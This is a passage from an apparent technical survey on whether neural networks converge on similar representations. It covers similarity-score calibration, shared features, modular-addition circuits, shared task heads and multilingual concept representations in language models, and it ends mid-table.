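Model depth also inflates similarity scores. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every pair of layers and report the best match. A model with 24 layers and another with 32 have 768 pairs of layers, and the highest of that many chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of ten. In simulations with pure noise, Gröger and colleagues found that the best CKA score rose with the number of layers.

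They correct for both effects by calibrating each score against shuffled data:

1. Compute the score s, including any search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle which caption goes with which picture, using the same shuffle for every layer, and repeat the whole computation, including the search. Do this 200 times.
3. Sort the 201 scores and take the 191st as a threshold τ, which unrelated representations would exceed at most 5% of the time.
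4. Report max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)).

With a threshold of 0.50, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20. Any score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same 1,024 pictures and captions. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well one set of vectors can be rotated onto another, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for nearest-neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that compares only short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the models' representations matched in which inputs were neighbours but not in how close those neighbours were.

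They therefore proposed a weaker claim, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods, and called it the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis after Plato's student. Two models with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, but not the reverse. The main evidence from Huh and colleagues still holds because it was based on nearest-neighbour overlap. Huh and colleagues had found only a very weak trend with CKA.

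Shuffling only tests whether two sets of activations are related. Two untrained language models given the same captions could pass this test, because captions that share words may get similar vectors even with random weights. A comparison between two language models therefore also needs untrained networks as a baseline. Pictures and captions have little in common on the surface, so comparing them is a better test of learned similarity.

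### Does calibration remove too much?

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that calibration can also remove a real trend when it is applied to the best score across layers. The chance level of CKA depends on a layer's effective number of dimensions, which can be much smaller than its width and varies from layer to layer. The pair of layers with the highest chance level therefore sets the threshold for the best score, even if a different pair matched best.

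Suppose a small language model's best score is 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one's is 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45. The calibrated scores are 0.38 and 0.27, so the larger model now looks less similar to the vision model than the small one does. Shi and colleagues found this kind of change in three of four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA score with vision models, where 1 means the score rises at every step in size and −1 means it falls at every step.

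| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead calibrated scores at a middle or final layer chosen in advance, the trend kept its original direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

Their explanation doesn't account for every result. They predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would survive if they calibrated each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum, but it reversed again, to −0.88. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families also had only three model sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

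More worryingly, these trends depend partly on how researchers prepare the activations before measuring similarity. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activation values and then scaled each vector to the same length. With this procedure, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for nearest-neighbour overlap. When Shi and colleagues skipped the clipping, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. A few very large activations may dominate the comparison if they are left in. The apparent growth of neighbour agreement with model size, which survived calibration, can therefore reverse without clipping, at least in this family.

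### Agreement on broad categories

In a small collection, an item's nearest neighbour may also be only loosely similar to it. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be any other car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with far more pictures and captions. With more to choose from, the vision model might pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Both choices would be reasonable, but the two models would no longer agree on the nearest neighbour.

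For one vision model and one language model, the overlap between their ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 image-text pairs to 0.008 with 15 million, or about one shared neighbour for every 12 images. Two models that worked with the same type of data still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours instead of the nearest ten, the agreement between vision and language stayed stable. So the two kinds of model share broad categories, such as cars, but mostly differ in which cars they place closest together.

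Shi and colleagues reply that the collapse comes at least partly from a change of scale, because ten neighbours cover a smaller region as the collection grows. But their own measurements fit the conclusion of Koepke and colleagues quite well, because a finer scale lowers the overlap only if the models disagree at that scale. When they increased a collection from 256 to 16,384 images, still using ten neighbours, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap hardly changed for pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed.

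The trend with capability also seems to have levelled off. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models in the original setup with 1,024 pairs. When they measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, models stronger than those in the 2024 study did not continue its trend. A straight line fitted to the older models predicted the stronger models' similarity to vision models less accurately than a simple average would have. The trend partly continued when they measured capability by text prediction or common-sense completion. They kept the vision models fixed, so the newer language models might still match better vision models more closely.

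Missing detail in the captions doesn't seem to explain the gap. Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a collection sorted into object categories, but agreement between vision and language models stopped improving at 100–250 words. When they compared the complete ranking of distances between pictures, vision and language models agreed only 51–58% as well as two vision models did. Six language models from different families, however, arranged captions within a single category similarly, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

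The comparison between language models is the most relevant to this report, and it suggests that their representations are much more alike than the vision–language scores would imply. But some of that agreement could come from the wording of the captions, which were identical for every model, or from the similar text the models learned from.

### Which relationships do models share?

Unlike nearest-neighbour overlap, CKA covers the whole collection and depends on numerical distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these two properties. To compare models globally without comparing numerical distances, it used minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points in a collection with the smallest possible total length of links and no loops. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

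On the same 204 pairs of models, this score also tended to rise with model size after calibration. You and colleagues then added distances to both measures. They weighted each shared neighbour or link by

exp(−|log(distance in model 1 / distance in model 2)| / t)

after putting the two models on a common scale, so that a smaller t demands closer agreement. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at t = 1, 0.39 at t = 0.1 and almost zero at t = 0.01. The average neighbour score kept 86% of its original value at t = 1, 39% at t = 0.1 and 6% at t = 0.01, and the tree score fell in nearly the same way.

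The weights can only lower a score, so some fall was inevitable. The trend with model size also flattened as the requirement became stricter, which is more informative. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them. The figures at t = 1 and t = 0.1 are roughly what mismatches of 10–15% would produce, so the models may still agree loosely on the distances between the inputs they both treat as related.

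The tree score is weaker evidence of global agreement than it appears. A minimum spanning tree always links each point to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model size.

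Different training objectives could lead two models to rank distances in the same order but differ in the distances themselves. Shi and colleagues studied an idealised case in which two learners are trained on the same kind of data with different objectives. With enough data, both learn the same ranking of distances, but one compresses the longer distances. In simulations, the two learners ranked the distances among eight test inputs identically in none of 96 pairs of runs with up to about 270 million training examples, and in 94 of 96 with about 17 billion. This doesn't explain the results of Gröger and colleagues, because most of the mismatch between real vision and language models is in the order of the distances. When Shi and colleagues stretched or compressed one model's distances in whatever order-preserving way fitted best, they explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a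 straight-line fit did.

Training methods can matter as much as the data. Shi and colleagues trained simple linear networks to reproduce their input and compared 48 pairs of separate runs at each of several dataset sizes. Without a penalty on large weights, no pair met the researchers' standard for agreement on neighbours or on CKA at any dataset size. With the penalty, the runs agreed reliably once they had about 4,000 examples. However, more realistic image classifiers agreed on neighbours even without the penalty when trained on 250,000 images, contrary to Shi and colleagues' prediction.

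### Do models share features?

In 2024, Lan and colleagues used the method from the previous section and found that the best-matched SAE features of different language models were arranged more similarly than random pairs of features. Bangachev and colleagues went further and asked whether shared features could explain why models' representations are similar.

One possible explanation is that each input has a small set of attributes, such as "dog", "outdoors" and "running", and that a model represents the input by adding up one direction for each attribute. The attributes belong to the input, so they are the same for every model, but the directions and their strengths vary. Two pictures that share many attributes would then be close together in any good model, even if the models disagree about exact distances, which is the pattern that Gröger and colleagues found.

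Bangachev and colleagues tested the idea by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 30 sets of representations from language, text-embedding, image and combined image–text models. They compared nearest neighbours across models using the original vectors, and again using lists of SAE features. The neighbours usually overlapped more when the features were used, especially between models for different types of data. They also matched individual features one to one across models, and the matched features were active on the same inputs far more often than they were after shuffling.

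The improvement might simply come from removing much of what all the inputs have in common, because Bangachev and colleagues discarded features that were active on more than 10% of inputs. In a separate experiment, subtracting each model's average vector also raised the agreement for every pair of models. To measure how much the sparse features add, we would need to compare them with ordinary vectors after this subtraction. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 4 billion parameters.

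Researchers also look for common structure by translating one model's vectors into another's. If the two spaces have similar enough shapes, this should work without examples of the same text in both models. A common method trains one map in each direction and requires that a vector translated there and back return to where it started, and that translated vectors as a group resemble the second model's own. Koepke and colleagues cite 2025 work by Jha and colleagues that translates embeddings this way, and work by Schnaus and colleagues that matches pictures to words without paired examples. Koepke and colleagues note that such successes come from restricted settings, including image collections with only 100 categories. Matching in these settings needs only broad agreement between the spaces, which their own experiments also found.

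The identifiability theorem already leads us to expect a linear map between the final layers of models with identical outputs. A rotation or reflection would be stronger evidence of similarity, because it preserves every distance and angle. Koepke and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Gupta and colleagues, who found that such a map can translate between separately trained models of images and text. But those models learned from pairs of images and captions, so their training favored similar arrangements of the two types of data.

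None of these methods shows that a matched feature has the same effect on both models' answers.

### A shared world or shared data?

Two language models might have similar representations of time because any good model must capture time's structure, or because both were trained on the same text. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested the influence of shared data directly in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*. They trained pairs of small models on datasets that shared a chosen proportion of examples, with the rest unique to each model. The models included image classifiers and small language models trained on Shakespeare or simple stories. They repeated each comparison with several random seeds.

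They also varied how much the models' tasks overlapped. They first gave the models different categories of data, but models that shared more categories also shared more training examples. To separate the two, they created 800,000 images that each contained a coloured shape and a digit. Both models saw the same images, and only the labels changed. At the lowest level of overlap, one model had to name the shape and the other the digit, while at the highest, both had to identify the shape, digit and colour together.

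In nearly all of Li and colleagues' experiments, networks had more similar representations when their training data or tasks overlapped more, and the effect was strongest when both kinds of overlap increased together. The result for tasks supports one of the reasons Huh and colleagues gave for convergence. It may be partly an artefact, though, because the number of possible labels rose from 8 or 10 to 800 as the tasks overlapped more. Networks that distinguish more classes may use more dimensions, which raises the score expected by chance on CKA, the main similarity measure in the experiments.

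The result for data shows that shared examples can make models more alike, but not how much of the similarity between commercial models comes from shared examples. Accidental patterns in a small dataset have a large influence on models trained on it, and two models that share the dataset will share those patterns. If models are converging on the structure of the world, this influence should shrink as datasets grow, and models trained on separate large datasets should become as similar as models trained on the same one. If they are mostly reproducing quirks of shared text, models trained on the same dataset should remain more similar. An experiment that varied the overlap between datasets at several dataset sizes could distinguish these possibilities.

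Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models on thousands of English words and found that the models agreed more about common words than about rare ones. The difference remained when they looked only at single-token words or at one part of speech. They attribute it to noise, since a model that has seen a word more often can estimate its meaning more accurately. But overlapping training data could also produce this pattern, since two training sets are more likely to share phrases that contain common words.

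Even separate datasets would have something in common, because people choose what to write about and what to photograph. Weddings, for instance, are common in both captions and photographs partly because people like to record them. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on separate samples of the same kind of data, such as faces, developed similar representations. Koepke and colleagues consider the broad agreement between vision and language models unsurprising, because the models' training data come from overlapping parts of the internet. Agreement between a vision model and a language model is less likely to come from copying the same sentences, but it could still reflect the same human interests.

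Some philosophers doubt that models are "converging on reality", even if their representations are similar. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models' vectors align but argues that Huh and colleagues misidentify the endpoint. They define it as a probability distribution over events, and representations cannot converge to a distribution because it is not itself a representation. Huh and colleagues could answer that they mean a representation of that distribution, as they sometimes write, but they would still need to explain what would make it represent the world rather than the training data.

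*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this difficulty to an old puzzle called the disjunction problem. A frog snaps at flies, but also at small dark pellets. Its visual signal could mean "fly", in which case snapping at pellets is a mistake, or "fly or pellet", in which case it isn't. Observing when the signal occurs can't settle which meaning is right, because both fit. Similarity scores have the same limitation. If two models group the same river pictures and captions together, both may represent rivers, or the kinds of scene that people photograph and describe when they write about rivers. The paper suggests looking instead at how models use their representations in tasks.

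## Do models that give the same answer compute it in the same way?

Researchers cannot yet trace every step by which a large language model uses its representations, but they can come close in small networks trained on a single arithmetic task. Several groups have analyzed networks that do modular addition. These networks give the same answers, but researchers disagree about whether the networks use the same method.

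### Two ways to add around a clock

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so on a 12-hour clock 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add this way on a clock with 59 positions. Some used ordinary attention, and others gave every token the same attention weight. Both kinds could reach 100% accuracy.

The most closely analysed networks had learned to place the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, the number a would sit at an angle of 30a degrees, so 10 would be at (0.50, −0.87) and 3 at (0, 1).

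The ordinary transformer adds the two angles, a method that Nanda and colleagues had found earlier and that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. For 10 and 3, the angles are 300° and 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, so the answer is 1. The network stores coordinates and not angles, so it has to use the identity

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

and a similar one for the sine. Both require multiplying a coordinate of one input by a coordinate of the other. Attention makes this possible, because it multiplies vectors by weights that themselves depend on the input.

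A network with uniform attention can't multiply in this way. It learned a method that Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza, which averages the two points instead. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07). The numbers 5 and 8 also add up to 1, and their midpoint is (−0.68, −0.18), which is on the same line through the centre but on the opposite side. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on this line, and every other answer has its own line. The network therefore only has to find the line closest to the midpoint, like finding the right slice of a pizza. That takes absolute values, which an MLP can easily compute.

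For a single circle, the two methods give each candidate answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(30° × (a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(15° × (a − b))| × cos(30° × (a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when c is the right answer, but the Pizza's extra factor shrinks every score when a and b are far apart on the circle. The right answer scores 0.71 for 5 + 8 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. For 1 + 7 it scores zero, because the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle. The pairs 2 and 8 and 3 and 9 have the same midpoint, so one circle can't distinguish these sums. The trained network compensated for this with several circles that arranged the numbers in different orders, so a pair on opposite sides of one circle was closer together on another. It got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it with one circle, and 91.4% when they left it with three.

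The two networks thus gave the same answers but different scores. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's score varied among pairs of inputs that were equally far apart, as a fraction of its overall variation. The figure was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. An outsider could have told the networks apart only by seeing the scores and knowing what to look for in them.

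Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks whose attention was a mixture of uniform and learned weights. As the learned share increased from one network to the next, the method changed quite sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, while accuracy stayed at 100%. Some networks seemed to use the Pizza on some circles and the Clock on the rest. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy had arranged the numbers in clean circles. The others had learned lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later work.

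### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. It starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, the numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 are evenly spaced, and so are those that leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The only number below 91 in both sets is 10.

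The number 59 has no such exact sets because it is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate ones. In their account, each neuron has a frequency and adds a wave of that frequency to the scores of the candidate answers. A wave that repeats six times over 59 numbers has peaks about ten apart, so if it raises the score of 7, it raises the scores of 17 and 27 almost as much. A neuron with a different frequency raises the scores of a different set. The table shows what two frequencies add to the scores when the right answer is 7.

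| Candidate answer | 7 | 17 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 6 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Frequency 3 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.99 |
| Total | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.97 |

The second frequency eliminates 17, but 27 still scores almost as high as 7, so the network needs more frequencies. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number needed for a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of the clock's size. When they trained networks on clocks of many sizes, the number of frequencies grew logarithmically in both kinds of transformer and in networks made only of MLP layers.

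They then replaced the neurons in trained networks with the best-fitting waves. In most settings the networks still got every sum right, which is good evidence that the waves capture what the neurons do. The fit is looser in the later layers of deeper transformers, where some neurons respond to the sum a + b rather than to a and b separately.

McCracken and colleagues accept that Clock and Pizza circuits can compute these waves in very different ways. They compare the circuits to two programs that search a network in the same order but store the list of places to visit differently. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further, arguing that the two architectures learn the same algorithm. They group all the neurons that belong to one learned representation and study the shape that the group's activity forms. They report that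 the shapes from both architectures are equivalent across hundreds of circuits. Any claim that the algorithms are the same still has to account for the differences in scores that Zhong and colleagues measured.

The disagreement is partly about what "the same algorithm" means. Two networks can match at one level of description and differ at another:

| Level of description | Clock and Pizza networks |
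|---|---|
| Answers | Same |
| Scores behind the answers | Different |
| How the network combines the inputs | Multiplying or averaging, though Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute that these are different algorithms |
| Overall strategy | Same, according to McCracken and colleagues |

The right level of description depends on what we want to predict. The abstract algorithm is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network will learn, but to predict which sums will fail if we remove all but one circle, we need to know which circuit the network has. With only one circle left, the Pizza network failed completely on pairs of numbers a certain distance apart, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance.

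A description can also be so abstract that it fits any network with the right answers, and then finding it in two networks doesn't show that they compute those answers in the same way. The abstract algorithm of McCracken and colleagues is more specific, because it wouldn't fit a network that had memorised all 3,481 sums on the 59-position clock. That network would give the same answers without using waves.

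### Similar activations and different answers

No one can list the circuits of a large language model in this way, so researchers have looked for indirect evidence. If models give the same answer because they represent and process a question similarly, their activations should be more alike on questions where they agree. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, report the opposite. They gave 800 multiple-choice and maths questions to 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and recorded the activations at the last token of each question. For the 14 smaller models, the average similarity between two models' activations, measured by CKA, was 0.906 on questions where they gave the same answer and 0.951 where they gave different answers.

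Usama and Chang also sorted the questions by how many of the 14 models got them right. CKA was 0.897 on the hardest questions and 0.830 on the easiest. In mathematics the pattern reversed, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. They suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed at it must work in similar ways. The Clock and the Pizza give reason to doubt this, since they show that at least two different circuits can do even simple addition.

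In another test, they trained a linear probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer a question correctly, then used the probe to predict a second model's success. The probe's predictions for the second model were right 66% of the time. When they removed the part of the activations that the probe relied on, only 1.5% of answers changed in a first test and 5.5% in a second test with more questions. They conclude that models share information about whether an answer is correct but hardly use it, and more generally that models encode questions alike but reason about them differently.

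The evidence for this is much weaker than it looks from the figures. The difficulty groups contained only 201 and 224 questions, while a typical activation in the larger models has thousands of numbers. Two models with random activations and a width of 4,096 would score 0.95 on 200 questions, according to the noise formula in the previous section. The chance level for real activations is lower, but a raw score of 0.9 is hard to interpret unless we know what that level is.

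Unequal numbers of questions could also produce the gap between same-answer and different-answer pairs. For random activations of that width, the expected score is 0.89 on 500 questions and 0.93 on 300, a difference almost as large as the reported gap between 0.906 and 0.951. Usama and Chang report only that the number of questions in each group varied from pair to pair. The gap might be an artefact if models usually agreed more often than they disagreed, but the true gap might be larger than reported if they disagreed more often.

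The two groups probably also contain different kinds of question. Two models that both fail a maths problem can give any two wrong numbers, but on a multiple-choice question they often pick the same wrong option. Maths problems may therefore be more common among the different answers. Most models will separate maths problems from multiple-choice questions, whatever else they represent, so the mixture of formats can raise or lower CKA.

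The difference between hard and easy questions is more difficult to explain away, because the groups are about the same size and nearest-neighbour overlap, which width does not inflate, was also higher for hard questions (0.645 against 0.584). However, Usama and Chang give exactly these figures for both five and ten neighbours, which would be a surprising coincidence. Within subjects, the gap was clear in science and in questions about common misconceptions, but close to zero in everyday reasoning. With 200 questions per subject, some of the hard or easy groups must be small, so differences in chance level could affect these gaps too.

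Usama and Chang's most useful result may be their comparison with untrained models. Models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models, and their neighbours also overlapped more. Usama and Chang infer that training makes models' representations less similar. A lower chance level could explain part of the fall in CKA, because trained activations may vary along fewer dimensions, but it would not explain the fall in neighbour overlap. The untrained models may have been more similar because they grouped questions by shared words, as they might with captions.

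Usama and Chang also found that CKA fell from 0.875 to 0.274 after the layer at which a probe could first predict correctness better than chance. They take this as a sign that models diverge when they produce an answer. But elsewhere they report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. And even models with identical outputs can have a low CKA.

The probe is only about three percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome, which would be right 62.9% of the time. It might also be detecting the kind of question, for instance a subject on which most models do badly. That clue would transfer between models, but there is no reason to expect a model to use it to choose an answer. If so, the low rate of changed answers would be unsurprising, and it would be weak evidence about whether the models share the representations they do use.

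The study supports the warning that a high raw CKA is poor evidence that two models compute an answer in the same way, since models that have learned nothing can score just as high. It does not support its main conclusion, and whether its models reasoned differently remains an open question. Braun and colleagues had already proved that similarity in representation need not match similarity in function, but they did not show that this mismatch occurs in language models.

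### Which words produce the answer?

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* whether two models rely on the same combinations of words when they predict the same next token. They call each combination an interaction and calculate its effect by hiding words from the model.

Suppose a prompt contains the words "time" and "flows", and we want to know why a model predicts "river". The score is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of "river". We run the model with both words hidden, with each one visible alone, and with both visible. In a made-up example, the scores might be:

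| Visible words | Score for "river" |
|---|---|
| Neither | −6 |
| "time" only | −5 |
| "flows" only | −3 |
| Both | 0 |

On its own, "time" adds 1 and "flows" adds 3. Together they would add 4 if their effects were independent, but in fact they add 6. The remaining 2 is the effect of the interaction between them. For any set S of words, the general formula is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(L)

where v(L) is the score when only the words in L are visible, and the sum runs over every subset L of S. For our two words it gives 0 − (−5) − (−3) + (−6) = 2.

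This is an AND interaction, which requires all its words to be present. Lou and colleagues also allowed OR interactions, which require only one. They split every score into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the split that minimized the total size of the effects so that a few interactions would explain most of the score. For each prompt, they used ten words, which required running the model 1,024 times. They kept only the strongest interactions, and counted one as shared if it appeared in both models and pushed the score in the same direction.

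Among recent models such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B, shared interactions accounted for 61–77% of the score by the researchers' measure, and for less among older models. Shared interactions tended to involve fewer words and have stronger effects than unshared ones.

This percentage makes the models look more alike than they are. For each prompt, a model had 2 to 22 shared interactions and 58 to 78 that the other model lacked. The unshared ones mostly cancelled out, and Lou and colleagues calculated the percentage after this cancellation. For example, if shared interactions add 3 to a score, and unshared ones add 10 and subtract 9, the shared ones count for 75%, although the total strength of the unshared ones is more than six times that of the shared ones. Lou and colleagues regard the cancelling effects as noise, but these effects could equally be details of how each model reaches its answer.

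Some overlap would also occur by chance. These counts imply that each model had about 80 strong interactions, out of roughly 2,000 possible ones. Two random sets of 80 would have about three interactions in common, and half of those would have the same sign. Two shared interactions are no more than chance would produce, but 22 are far more. A fairer baseline would be higher, because strong interactions often involve only a few words, and there are far fewer possible interactions of that kind.

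The choice of prompts and models also matters. The study used 20 prompts from each of two collections and, for each pair of models, a target token that both ranked highly, so both models had to raise its score somehow. One of the recent models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, is a further-trained version of a Llama model, so its similarity to LLaMA3-8B is not independent evidence. Two of the less similar models, BERT and RoBERTa, were trained to fill in missing words rather than continue a text, which may explain their low scores better than their age does.

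Interactions are also a property of the outputs. Calculating them doesn't involve activations, so two models that gave the same scores for all 1,024 versions of a prompt would have the same interactions however they worked inside. Shared interactions are still better evidence of similar computation than a single shared answer, because they show that the answer depends on the same words in both models. If "flows" and "time" jointly produce "river" in one model and "time" alone does so in the other, the models compute the answer differently. But if both models depend on the pair, one might still have memorised a common phrase while the other used a more general representation of time.

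### Shared components and different answers

Different answers can also come from the same representations. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, investigated why a model's success at a task depends so much on how people phrase the request. When they used different prompts to ask a Llama model for antonyms of the same words, its accuracy varied by up to a factor of four.

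Yang and colleagues compared prompts that describe a task, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with prompts that give examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". They examined the model's attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention block, and multiplied each head's output by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it favoured. One head favoured words such as "cities" and "towns" for both prompts above. When the task was to name a product's manufacturer, the same head favoured "companies". They call these heads lexical task heads because their output names the task rather than the answer.

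On average, 73% of the lexical task heads for a task were the same for both styles of prompt. The criterion was fairly loose, since a head qualified if one of its top ten tokens was on a list of task words for at least 10% of the prompts. Yang and colleagues therefore tested whether the heads had the same effect. They averaged the heads' activations over many prompts of one style and patched the result into a prompt such as "Japan:", which doesn't specify a task. Activations from descriptions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts, but activations from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not improve it.

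The same heads were involved when the model failed, but fewer were active and their outputs were smaller. In some failed prompts, Yang and colleagues replaced the heads' activations with amplified averages from successful prompts, and the model then answered correctly. Other heads, which retrieve the answer, also gave more weight to the right word after this change.

In other cases, a second task interfered. One prompt read "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". The model was supposed to name the car's manufacturer, Dodge, but it answered "America". North Korea both produces the Hwasong-6 missile and is its country of origin, so the example fits two tasks. Prompts with such an example activated the heads for naming a country more strongly and the heads for naming a producer more weakly.

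These heads are only part of the explanation, since activating them recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Davidson and colleagues had earlier found that other task representations, known as function vectors, come from mostly different heads for the two styles of prompt. The tasks could also be described in a word or two, and searching for task words would miss any representation that doesn't correspond to one.

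These findings are each about a single model, so they don't show that different models share task representations. But if one model can give different answers using the same heads, two models with a common representation could also give different answers. Suppose two models would disagree on a question 40% of the time if they shared a representation and 60% of the time if they didn't. Seeing them disagree would lower the probability of a shared representation from 50% to only 40%.

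## Do different languages use the same features inside one model?

Representations are easier to compare across two languages in one model than across two models, because text in both languages passes through the same weights and residual stream. We can directly measure how similar the activations for a French sentence and its Chinese translation are at a given layer, without first fitting a map between two sets of coordinates. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) distinguishes three accounts of what a model might do with different languages.

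In one account, the model turns the French word "fleur" into a concept of a flower that belongs to no language, works with that concept, and chooses a word only near the end. In a second, the languages also share a space, but English dominates it because most of the training text was in English. In a third, the model processes each language largely separately, so "fleur" and its Chinese equivalent "花" activate different features, and the model has to learn how to get from one language to the other.

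The accounts predict different results when researchers move activations between languages. If the space is neutral, an activation for "flower" should work equally well in a Chinese prompt whichever language it came from. If English dominates, activations from English should work best. If the routes are separate, activations from another language should hardly work.

### English words in the middle layers

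Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (*Do Llamas Work in English?*, 2024) looked for an internal language in Meta's Llama-2 models, whose training text was about 90% English. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave "fleur" and left the translation blank. They read the middle layers with the logit lens, which multiplies a layer's activation by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the final vector, to show which token the model would favour if it stopped at that layer.

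In the first half of the layers, neither the English nor the Chinese word had any noticeable probability. The probability of "flower" then rose sharply, and "花" overtook it only near the end. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, English led from about layer 41 to layer 70.

The logit lens only measures how well an activation matches each token's vector, so it can't establish that the model translates French into English and then English into Chinese. A language-neutral concept could also match the English word best. Wendler and colleagues sketch how this might happen. In a made-up example of their idea, each vector has two numbers. The first measures the concept of a flower, and the second measures language, with English positive and Chinese negative. Because the model has seen much more English, the unembedding of "flower" has a larger concept part than that of the Chinese word.

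| Token | Unembedding | Score at a middle layer, activation (10, 0) | Score at the last layer, activation (10, −5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| flower | (0.90, 0.44) | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| 花 | (0.60, −0.80) | 6.0 | 10.0 |

The middle activation contains no information about language, yet the logit lens makes "flower" about 20 times as likely as "花".

Wendler and colleagues favour this interpretation. They measured how strongly the activations pointed in directions that affect token scores. This stayed low until the last ten layers, where Chinese became dominant, so much of what the middle layers contained could not be seen with the logit lens. They conclude that the model works with concepts, but that these are biased towards English.

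Part of English's lead may also come from how the tokenizer splits words. All the Chinese words in the study were single tokens, but many of the German, French and Russian ones were not. When the task was to repeat a word, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of its English equivalent, while for the other languages the English word's probability rose first.

Models trained on other mixes of languages help separate the two interpretations. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, and found the reverse pattern. When the model processed English text, its middle layers were closer to Chinese tokens. In BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix, no language was clearly closest in the middle layers, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning.

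BLOOM nevertheless represented translations similarly. Wu and colleagues ran it and three other models on 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations. In all four models, a sentence's activation was more similar to that of its translation than to those of unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. A model can therefore have a shared space that doesn't look like English. They call this space a semantic hub, after a theory that one region of the human brain combines meaning from sight, hearing and other sources.

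A sentence and its translation also share a topic, so similar representations don't prove that the model encodes their exact meaning in the same way. Wu and colleagues used a stricter control when comparing English sentences with formulas that state who did what. For a sentence like "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", they swapped the two names in the formula, which changed its meaning but kept the same words. In most models, the correct formula was still closer to the sentence than the swapped one, though BLOOM did little better than chance. A similar control would make the comparison of translations more convincing.

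### Changing the concept and the language separately

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to test whether models use these shared representations. They gave the 32-layer version of Llama 2 two prompts. One asked for the Italian translation of a German word, such as the word for "book", and the other for the Chinese translation of a French word, such as the word for "lemon". They copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

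| Layer patched | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
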